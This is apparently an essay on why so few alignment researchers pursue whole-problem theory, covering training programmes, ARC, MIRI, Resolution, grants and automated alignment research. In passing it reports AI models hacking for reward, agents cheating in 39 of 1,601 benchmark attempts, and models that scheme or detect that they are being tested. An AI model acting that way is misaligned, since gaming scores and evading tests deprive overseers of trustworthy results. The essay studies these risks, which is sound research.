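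If peer teaching works, it could greatly increase the number of trainees per mentor. An expert who teaches three people, each of whom teaches three more, reaches 12 people for the effort of teaching three. Mistakes spread the same way, and a beginner may not notice them. Peer teaching also seems better suited to published mathematics than to an originator's unwritten sense of which problems matter.

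The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so they could do that. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there to think about the whole problem and that nobody expected much progress in a month. People who have spent years in universities and jobs that reward results apparently need persuading to work on something slow.

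A month later, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. They were still in touch with an average of about seven people from it. These scores are very good, but people tend to rate things highly when they have just enjoyed a month with interesting company. Whether any of them will still be doing this work in 2028 matters more for the replacement rate. Some never planned to, since they were going into governance or public communication. The organisers plan another seminar and a longer fellowship.

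MATS has instead moved towards supporting fewer people for longer. Its Residency, announced in August 2026, will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. One of its three tracks is only for people founding a new research agenda or organisation, not extending an existing one. The Residency comes closer than any of the shorter programmes to what yams and colleagues said Connectors need. It could also help trainees become mentors, because it gives them time to build something that others can join. But because it covers all of AI safety, many of the places may go to narrow agendas, and the first residents don't start until early 2027.

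None of the completed programmes had a comparison group. People who apply to Dovetail or AFFINE already care about these questions, and the organisers choose the most promising, so some would have become researchers anyway. Only MATS is large enough to do much better. It could compare the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with those who narrowly got an offer. The two groups should be fairly similar, so a difference in how many were still doing theory after three years would be much more informative than a satisfaction score.

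### Whom to recruit

Wentworth thinks these programmes are training the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says that most newcomers in recent years came through university effective altruism clubs. He describes them as fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates from fairly standard universities, and doesn't think they have the skill to see how to approach the hardest problems. He thinks this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in most other technical subjects, including machine learning, doesn't give people comparable general skills. He tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

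He doesn't insist on the qualification and has only an undergraduate degree himself, though he has studied a great deal since. He would like physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that other researchers don't draw them towards easier problems. He saw the beginnings of such a community at the ILIAD conference.

If he is right, selection matters much more than teaching. Suppose only one trainee in ten has the background to make progress, and half of those who have it stay. Then 5% stay overall, and the replacement rate in the earlier example falls from 0.6 to 0.15. Recruiting only people with the background would raise it to 1.5, with the same mentors and fellowship.

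One reviewer of the essay objected that Wentworth had his facts wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. The available data partly support the reviewer. Rocket and colleagues report that 48% of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 were studying for a bachelor's degree, master's degree or PhD. So about half weren't students at all, and some of the students were doing doctorates. Applicants to the next four programmes were also more qualified than Wentworth's description suggests, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*:

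| Highest level of education | Summer 2024 | Winter 2024–25 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 44% | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Master's | 32% | 34% | 33% | 36% |
| Doctoral | 20% | 24% | 27% | 28% |

More than half of the applicants in every cohort were above bachelor's level, which is evidence against the view that the field recruits mainly undergraduates, at least at MATS. But someone with a doctorate may still have first heard about alignment at a student club, and the people in a more selective programme could be quite different from those in the clubs that feed it. The figures also don't show how many of the doctorates were in physics, and Wentworth doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning is equivalent. His claim about physicists could be true even if he was wrong about who goes to MATS.

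He bases that claim on his own experience of who sees a way forward once they understand the problem. Nobody has run a fair test, which would give people from several fields the same problem and the same support. Individual cases are mixed. eregis, a physicist, got stuck on ELK but did better with ARC's later problems, while Jacob Hilton's doctorate was in set theory. According to MATS, strong applicants to its theory track have included philosophers and economic theorists as well as physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Demski wants both philosophical and mathematical skill, and treats a researcher's ability as roughly the product of the two, so an excellent mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to tell which theorems would be useful.

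Whole-problem programmes also have to compete for these people. In the summer 2026 applications, mathematical ability was the strongest predictor of whether an interpretability stream ranked an applicant. With other scores held equal, an applicant one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked. A physics postdoc who applies to MATS can therefore probably choose between several streams, and most of the empirical ones can offer a paper by the end and a clearer route to a job.

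## The rival explanation: researchers judge other work more useful

A physicist who could work on theory may join an interpretability stream for the job prospects, or because they believe interpretability will do more to make AI safe. If most of the field holds that belief after careful thought, whole-problem paradigms have few researchers for a good reason, and better journals, grants and mentors wouldn't attract many more.

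Some of the best arguments for this explanation come from people who work on whole-problem approaches. Christiano runs ARC, but he thinks most alignment researchers should work on something else.

### Why work on current models became more attractive

In the June 2026 argument over *PSA*, a commenter who was apparently Christiano wrote that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems in real systems get closer to the ones people worry about in the long run. In 2016, nobody could study an AI that cheated to get a high score on a difficult real task. Ten years later, *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. Christiano thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between that model and one that would try to take over a government. If so, experiments on current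 models are much better evidence about dangerous ones than they were a decade ago.

Researchers may also not need a method that works at every level of capability. If they can align an AI slightly more capable than people, that AI might help them align a more capable one, and so on. The commenter who counted a few hundred direct alignment researchers described this as "building the plane as we fly it", and thought growing interest in this approach partly explains why incremental work gets so much more investment.

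This plan has the same inductive structure as amplification, but leaves each generation to work out how to align the next. It also has a similar weakness, because ten steps that each have an independent 95% chance of going well have only about a 60% chance of all going well. Another commenter pointed out that each generation must also have enough time to do the work before developers build its successor.

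### Trial and error when the first failure may be fatal

Another commenter on *PSA* gave a less flattering reason for the lack of theorists. About five years earlier, people had assumed that very capable AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and hoped those insights would also help them steer it. Then developers built it mostly by trial and error, with huge amounts of computation and data. The commenter expected alignment to develop the same way, through work on narrow questions such as whether monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal that it is going wrong.

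The commenter who was apparently Christiano answered that ARC's theory has an obvious use, since ARC wants to apply it to language models. Many theorists had also expected for years that such models could scale. Christiano wrote in 2016 that a large neural network trained by reinforcement learning might plausibly reach human-level cognition. The objection is therefore stronger against programmes that need a general theory of intelligence than against ARC's.

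People were canning food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and they had steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. General relativity is a good counterexample to this pattern of practice preceding theory, because Einstein worked out most of it before anyone made the observations that confirmed it.

But early canners could make mistakes and try again. After an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, others carried on making explosives. If an AI that escapes human control can stop anyone from regaining it, nobody gets to learn from that failure. As one commenter put it, understanding lets people get something right on the first attempt. Without germ theory, for example, someone might not think of boiling the can.

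Nuclear reactors are an intermediate case. Before anyone built a self-sustaining one, physicists knew from theory that a chain reaction would die out if each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, and grow exponentially if it caused more. A reaction that fades at an average of 0.99 would grow about 20,000-fold in 1,000 generations at 1.01. Physicists couldn't calculate the actual average from first principles, partly because it depended on trace impurities, so they measured it in small experimental piles to find out how close they were to the dangerous threshold of one.

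Alignment researchers have plenty of experiments but no equally clear threshold. This seems a good reason to want some theory, though it doesn't show that any existing programme will supply it. Critics of theory also pointed out that people can delay superintelligent AI only for a limited time, so learning what they can from weaker systems may be the only realistic option.

### The odds Christiano gives

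*Returning to ARC* quantifies this trade-off. Christiano guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

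In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but companies might still apply them badly. Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He also says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work. He still believes the safety community undervalues ARC's work.

These views are consistent if whole-problem work is useful but very few people do it. Suppose 300 people doing incremental work reduce the risk by five percentage points in total, or about 0.017 points each, while ten people at ARC reduce it by 0.4 points, or 0.04 each. The incremental work reduces the risk by more than ten times as much in total, but the average person at ARC reduces it by more than twice as much as the average person elsewhere. In that case, the field should keep most people where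 they are but move some to ARC.

The conclusion depends heavily on ARC's chance of success. If it is 1% instead of 10%, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, each person at ARC contributes 0.004 points, and moving there is a mistake. Careful researchers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about that chance, and nobody can check who is right. This disagreement could explain why so few people work at ARC.

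### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

Researchers deciding whether to work on amplification could read detailed criticism of it from 2018, when MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections along with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of aligned parts needn't be aligned as a whole.

He compared it to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't express their own taste when the room orders from a restaurant. In amplification, thousands of well-meaning people might each spend a day on one small piece of a problem. If together they produce a plan that none of them understands, there is no obvious way for their good intentions to affect it.

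Yudkowsky imagined a large group of workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He could imagine them doing it only by carrying out the steps of some other intelligent algorithm without knowing what the steps were for, and that algorithm might have aims of its own.

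Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, so he wanted to start with weak agents that did no such optimisation and combine them without introducing any. But he agreed that amplification fails if the group can become more capable only by running an optimisation process that nobody in it has aligned. That leaves a factual disagreement about whether people can split hard intellectual work into steps that keep it under their control. Christiano suggested finding and testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Ought's experiments came closest to such a test, but they were too small to settle the disagreement.

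Yudkowsky's other main objection was that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them, though he was excited by the idea that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too. For example, building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. An AI that could imitate people that well might already be dangerous.

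A rough imitation loses the guarantee. Suppose an AI writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also makes the computer's memory send out radio signals. Developers can easily test whether the program solves the cubes, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible. He was relying on two further methods, one that would let a smarter overseer inspect a model's reasoning and one that would find situations in which a model would behave badly. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either method was impossible.

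ARC's later work on eliciting latent knowledge and estimating rare failures looks a lot like an attempt to supply those two methods, which fits his account of why he moved on from amplification.

Despite these objections, Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano was harsher about MIRI's agent foundations research, which looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". A newcomer persuaded by both critiques would have joined neither programme.

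### Matolcsi's objections to ARC's programme

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and had become very sceptical of its programme by the time he left. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) explains why. ARC hoped to train an explanation of a network's behaviour alongside the network, using a score for the explanation's quality. People wouldn't be able to read the explanation, but an algorithm could use it to predict rare failures.

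Matolcsi's biggest worry was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the outside world, and an explanation of the model can't include all of history. ARC's method therefore has to accept some patterns as brute facts about the training data. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it will never detect a model that behaves nicely only to gain power later. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which patterns the method should accept as brute facts.

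He also worried about how much computation the algorithm would need. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the algorithm may end up rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. That could take far more computation than training the model did, and the algorithm might still not reach the part of the model that matters for deception.

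In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, replied that its researchers now had much clearer answers. They expect to explain everything in a purely computational setting. For example, they should be able to work out from a chess program's structure how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a lot of games. They need brute facts only for data from the outside world, and they want the simplest set that will do. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. They also no longer require the explanation to cover every unimportant detail, because the algorithm can work those out by spending more time on a question.

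This deals with the Obama example fairly well, although ARC admits in the reply that the part about outside data has had less attention. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the 2026 update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

ARC has also begun to get results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the aim with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is

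10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸,

so someone running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all. Real networks presumably have much messier structure. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which covers simple networks with random weights, the method sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% even when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling with similar computation to be likely to catch it.

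That is real progress, but Matolcsi's objections are mostly about trained networks, and Christiano said in the discussion of his return that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest ones.

People who have seen the programme from inside still disagree about it. According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower. Another critic became more favourable after about three months at ARC and wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, which he calls a "nuanced 'I was wrong' post". Matolcsi admitted that he had never fully understood how Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu thought about the agenda. He may have been pessimistic partly because he lacked their tacit knowledge, but a programme that a full-time researcher can't understand after 15 months has a serious problem anyway.

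### Soares and the hard bits

The opposing view is that most researchers are mistaken about what matters. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, went through about a dozen proposals and asked what each would do about a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but once people became capable enough, they invented birth control.

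Soares thought most plans relied on this problem not arising. Someone who trains an AI to be truthful still has to explain why it would stay truthful after the turn. In ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, the reporter might suddenly be unable to read the AI's new concepts. Soares supported interpretability but thought its researchers weren't ambitious enough. He made exceptions for natural abstractions and for work by Kosoy and a few others, though he didn't expect that research to succeed soon either.

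Soares said the field was heading for "death by problem not assailed". He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated agendas like natural abstractions, even if not every agenda had good odds by itself. This is an argument for more whole-problem work, but hiring more people at ARC wouldn't have satisfied him, since he thought ARC's plan missed the problem too.

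Christiano answered in the comments that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. ARC's researchers write down specific ways an AI might gain abilities outside training, such as reasoning from a causal model of the world, following longer chains of logic, or learning by trial and error after release. Then they ask whether an alignment method would still work. Christiano had found real difficulties this way but nothing that looked fatal, and he suspected that the vagueness of Soares's argument hid its flaws. Wentworth objected that describing the problem concretely might be the hardest part of solving it. Christiano explained that by "concrete" he meant examples of how particular plans fail, which don't require a formal definition.

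Christiano's argument is stronger on method, because a researcher can't do much with a warning that isn't tied to a particular mechanism. But Soares could still be right about the danger.

Two other replies fit the rival explanation. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that his plans didn't deal much with a sharp left turn and said this was mostly because he didn't expect one. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave Soares's view about a 20% chance of being right. Both had considered the problem and explained why they weren't organising their work around it.

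### How theory and engineering separated at OpenAI

Ngo has since become much more critical of the field. His *What just happened?* (2026) argues that, whatever the theoretical merits of amplification and debate, the engineering they were supposed to justify diverged from them almost immediately. Researchers at OpenAI presented training on human feedback as a first step towards scalable oversight. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments and went on to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Amplification's safety argument relied heavily on imitating people, but in the language-model work the researchers added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

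Ngo says the next step in scalable oversight more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on it, and neither got very far.

The first step, training on human feedback, was very useful to OpenAI. Ngo points out that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without this training. Beth Barnes replied that the comparison probably makes the smaller model look better than it is, since it had trained on such ratings. Even so, OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to continue with human feedback and no comparable reason to continue with amplification.

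If Ngo is right, OpenAI's researchers kept the part that made better products and dropped amplification, but not because a proper test had shown it didn't work. Some of them may sincerely have thought they needed stronger models first. Irving recalled that they had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger. The 2018 amplification paper had to use an algorithm in place of a person, so waiting for better models wasn't unreasonable.

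Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, so he reconstructs the earlier years from books, public writing and conversations. He also says he deliberately gave people's stated motives less weight than his community usually does. He applies this to himself, writing that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined.

### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI had done more than any other organisation to promote theoretical work, but it kept its research private by default because it feared speeding up AI capabilities. Outsiders therefore couldn't learn from the work or build on it, though Ngo counts the decision as a sign of integrity. In 2024 MIRI closed its technical programme and turned to policy.

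Some people think MIRI's public pessimism also put others off its kind of research. In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect very capable AI to kill everyone, including the argument that failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. He was scathing about most existing research. One reader replied that when someone so respected writes angrily that other people can't do original work, people stop proposing plans, and even those who think they have a solution decide to keep quiet.

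This is plausible, especially for beginners, but it is one reader's prediction. Nobody seems to have counted the people who gave up. The pessimism could also have encouraged people by convincing them that the problem was neglected. Soares praised everyone whose plan he criticised and said he would love to see more people attack the central problems. MIRI's own move to policy may have discouraged people more than anything its staff wrote, since a newcomer could reasonably ask why they should take up research that its best-known supporters had stopped funding.

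### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Senior researchers with secure funding would be the most informative people to study, because they don't need a quick paper or a renewed grant. If incentives are the main obstacle, we would expect many of them to move to whole-problem work. If they mostly choose the same topics as everyone else, that suggests judgement matters more than incentives.

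Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on this. The clearest individual case is Christiano, who chose ARC as his main focus even though his roles in government and at the OpenAI Foundation gave him plenty of other influential work. But ARC's agenda is largely his own, so his choice is weak evidence of what other senior researchers would do. Shlegeris, his co-author on amplification, chose to work on AI control instead.

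A survey could ask 100 such people what they work on now and what they would work on with ten years of guaranteed pay. If 3 of them do whole-problem work now, incentives explain little if 5 would like to do it, and a lot if 30 would. The waiting list for theory at MATS is already some evidence of unmet demand among junior researchers.

Even a good survey would have trouble separating incentives from beliefs. A member of ACS, a group that studies agents made up of other agents, replied to Ngo that the group had ideas in early 2023 for making language models more capable but chose to work on theory instead. It then had trouble retaining people and getting funding. The commenter thought that most people in this situation gradually come to believe that the better-paid work is also harmless or helpful. If this is common, researchers could sincerely report a judgement that their incentives had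 produced.

One way to test this explanation is to follow people whose incentives change. Ngo became more critical after leaving OpenAI, but he may have left because his views were already changing. A better test would compare many researchers before and after they receive long, unconditional grants.

The programmes' own results should also help. Christiano says ARC's current bet is specific enough that, if it fails, its researchers have a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. A clear failure would support the judgement of the people who stayed away from ARC, though it would have little bearing on Kosoy's programme or on debate.

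## Large organisations, large grants and automated research

Many of the remedies described so far were cheap. ARC's first contest paid out $274,000, and Dovetail's first cohort had a $60,000 grant. Since 2025, two much larger efforts have tried to change the conditions researchers work under. The UK's Alignment Project paid academics from many fields to work on alignment, and Resolution is building one large organisation in which AI would do much of the research.

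### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charitable funders. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants. Its organisers tend to call it a £30 million fund.

According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. An even split would have given each project £450,000. AISI could also offer cloud computing and advice from one of its alignment researchers. It shortlisted 101 of about 800 applications and helped those applicants improve their plans before the final decision.

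The money went to mathematicians, learning theorists, economists and cognitive scientists, among others. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, both economists, are studying the rules and incentives around an AI system, including what it should remember and what it should forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Today's optimisers find good solutions, but developers can't easily predict which solution they will find. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser should behave according to a known probability distribution, which might help developers predict and steer what training produces. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, got a grant for Scientist AI.

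Of these three, only Scientist AI is a route to safe AI in its own right. But researchers could publish the optimiser work in an established field, as others have done with debate and regret bounds, so it wouldn't put a junior researcher's career at risk.

The grants are less than a year old, so it's too soon to judge the results. A more immediate problem is that an economist who has spent a year learning about alignment may have no obvious way to continue. In February AISI expected to open a second round in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. AISI doesn't give a reason for the change, but several of the people who ran the project have left to start Resolution.

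### One organisation, several bets

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Three of its seven founders came from AISI, including AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The other four came from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

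Resolution aims to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. The five small whole-problem programmes in Arb Research's 2025 survey had 11–43 between them, so this would be a large increase, even though some of the new staff will be engineers or run experiments.

Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, the founders want principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well under supervision will also behave well in situations people can't control. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions about training, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for neural networks.

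Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that researchers can study superintelligent AI in advance in three ways. They can experiment on the most advanced models they have, which is mostly what AI companies do. They can design a small experiment to reproduce one particular obstacle. Or they can write a mathematical model of the future system. He gave debate as an example of why the first isn't enough. When current models debate, they become much less accurate after a few turns, which presumably wouldn't happen with superintelligent debaters. A theorist can still work out what superintelligent debaters would do.

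The founders don't think any single approach is highly likely to work, so they plan to run several. The first areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", the bundles of related traits that models pick up from human writing. Research directors will report to Irving and have a lot of control over the direction, hiring and culture of their own areas. Soares has observed that people capable of leading alignment research nearly always go their own way. This arrangement suits such people because they don't have to agree on a direction.

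One reason for the areas to share an organisation is that the founders expect them to fill each other's gaps. For example, debate might be safe if both debaters play perfectly, but that is no use if training never produces such debaters. Learning theory might show whether it does. Separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would manage only four exchanges in two years. A more practical reason is that AI companies may share their best models only with organisations that have very good security, which a small non-profit would struggle to afford.

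Joining an AI company would have solved the problem of access, but the founders gave two reasons for staying independent. They said "We might need to yell", meaning that outsiders can more easily warn the public if alignment turns out to be too hard. They also thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Irving thinks the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them for so long. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the new organisation in *Import AI 461*, partly because it could raise the alarm about companies like his.

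Irving has since said that the line about yelling was misleading because it suggested one big warning at the end. He would rather publish obstacles as his researchers find them and celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already treat proofs that a technique can't settle P versus NP as major results, and he hopes to build a similar culture.

### What $160 million can buy

By August 2026, Resolution had a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder so far.

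The base grant is 1,800 times the size of Dovetail's but wouldn't last long at the planned scale. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advert from September, offers philosophers between $236,000 and $930,000 a year. If the average salary across the organisation is $450,000, a staff of 60 costs $27 million a year. The base grant would cover these salaries for four years, with nothing left for computing, which is central to the plan. The founders have said they are preparing to raise at least ten times their original target of $100–150 million if the approach looks promising.

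Resolution merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff by August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Part of that growth came from people moving from other alignment jobs, at AISI and Timaeus. The same is probably true of its agent foundations team. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, by Jeremy Gillen, lists Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as the first members. Five people is a lot in an area where eight FTEs were counted in 2025, but Gillen presents their work as continuing MIRI's old programme and wants to recruit "additional experienced researchers" next.

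When Resolution launched, its founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers was already making it hard for funders to spend their money, and that Resolution might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. They didn't plan to hire anyone who still needed substantial mentoring, and accepted that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. They said this would be bad, because new ideas become more valuable once AI can carry them out, and in science a steady supply of new ideas has depended on contact between generations.

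They asked for suggestions, such as positions for younger researchers with their own research agendas. Gillen's team has already changed the original plan slightly and now intends to take interns and junior researchers later.

Resolution has little research to report so far, since six months is a short time to start an organisation and solve anything. In September it was still working out the first agenda for its philosophy team. Its agent foundations team has begun projects on how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and the foundations of game theory.

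### Why theory might suit AI

Resolution is counting on AI to do much of the work because there are so few experienced people to hire. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a computer can check a proof. An AI can therefore try many arguments and keep the valid ones without a person reading them all. The founders also want to check ideas against both theory and experiments, so that each can catch mistakes the other misses.

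AI can now do extremely hard mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But Bernhard Riemann had stated that problem precisely in 1859, while alignment theorists still have to work out which statements are worth proving.

Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People learn to do it through long experience and intensive mentoring, and the founders wrote at launch that AI models were clearly worse at it than the best researchers. Irving hopes people will concentrate on definitions while AI proves the resulting conjectures, finds counterexamples and runs numerical experiments.

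How much AI helps depends on how theorists spend their time. Suppose AI makes everything except choosing definitions and problems ten times faster. If choosing takes half of a theorist's time, a project that took 100 weeks would take 50 + 5 = 55 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

| Share of time spent choosing | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
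| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This may be too pessimistic, because fast proofs should help people choose definitions as well. A student on Kosoy's programme might now spend two years on one definition. If AI could work out a definition's consequences in a week, the student could try dozens in that time and learn from each failure. Irving also suspects that good definitions may be fairly easy to find, since so few people have looked. The limit would then apply mainly to deciding whether a definition captures what people care about, which no proof can settle.

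Researchers at Resolution disagree about how much automation will achieve. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help his team, though he thinks it's worth trying. The philosophy team may study whether alignment researchers should delegate conceptual reasoning to AI and, if so, how much.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from work on specific, known problems rather than whole-problem approaches. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about half an hour, got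 a score and tried again.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents were trying to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method couldn't do well by fixing two benchmarks and ignoring a third. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvements carried over to it.

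The results carried over to the hidden benchmark, where the top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers' ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

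The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed in score only by chance, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. But being able to make 150 cheap attempts is also a real advantage of automated research.

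Deception and sycophancy are favourable cases for automated research because people had already decided what to measure. The agents could find out quickly whether an idea worked, and a mistake in a small test model did no harm. Someone looking for a definition of alignment has none of these advantages. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

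The agents mostly settled on whatever approach dominated the existing literature, which gives less reason to hope that AI will start new research programmes. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that another AI rated as new, the winning methods became more novel than the human ones. In behavioural tests, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents can leave the standard approach when required to, but researchers had to test whether the change helped.

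The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. This was fairly easy to catch because the rules were clear. A rule against convincing but wrong arguments would be much harder to write.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that researchers should take advantage of this difference. He expects people to be reasonably good at judging automated experiments, since they have a good record of judging ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to judge because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. He would automate the experiments first and use them to test methods for checking conceptual work, such as scalable oversight. He also warns that alignment is a young field with few examples of good research and few experts to give feedback. This would be a particular problem for whole-problem programmes. Automation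 is attractive there because few people do the work, but this also leaves AI with very little to learn from.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, had helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), one of the strongest arguments against relying on automation. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. It argues that even if none of the AIs deliberately sabotages the work, people could end up confident that a dangerous system is safe.

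They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. If people reward an AI for research they approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more work to read, and may eventually face arguments they can't follow.

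Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people start with a 50% chance that a new AI is scheming, and then get ten papers that each make it twice as likely that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about

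0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is roughly fifty times higher. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions like this, and nobody may notice.

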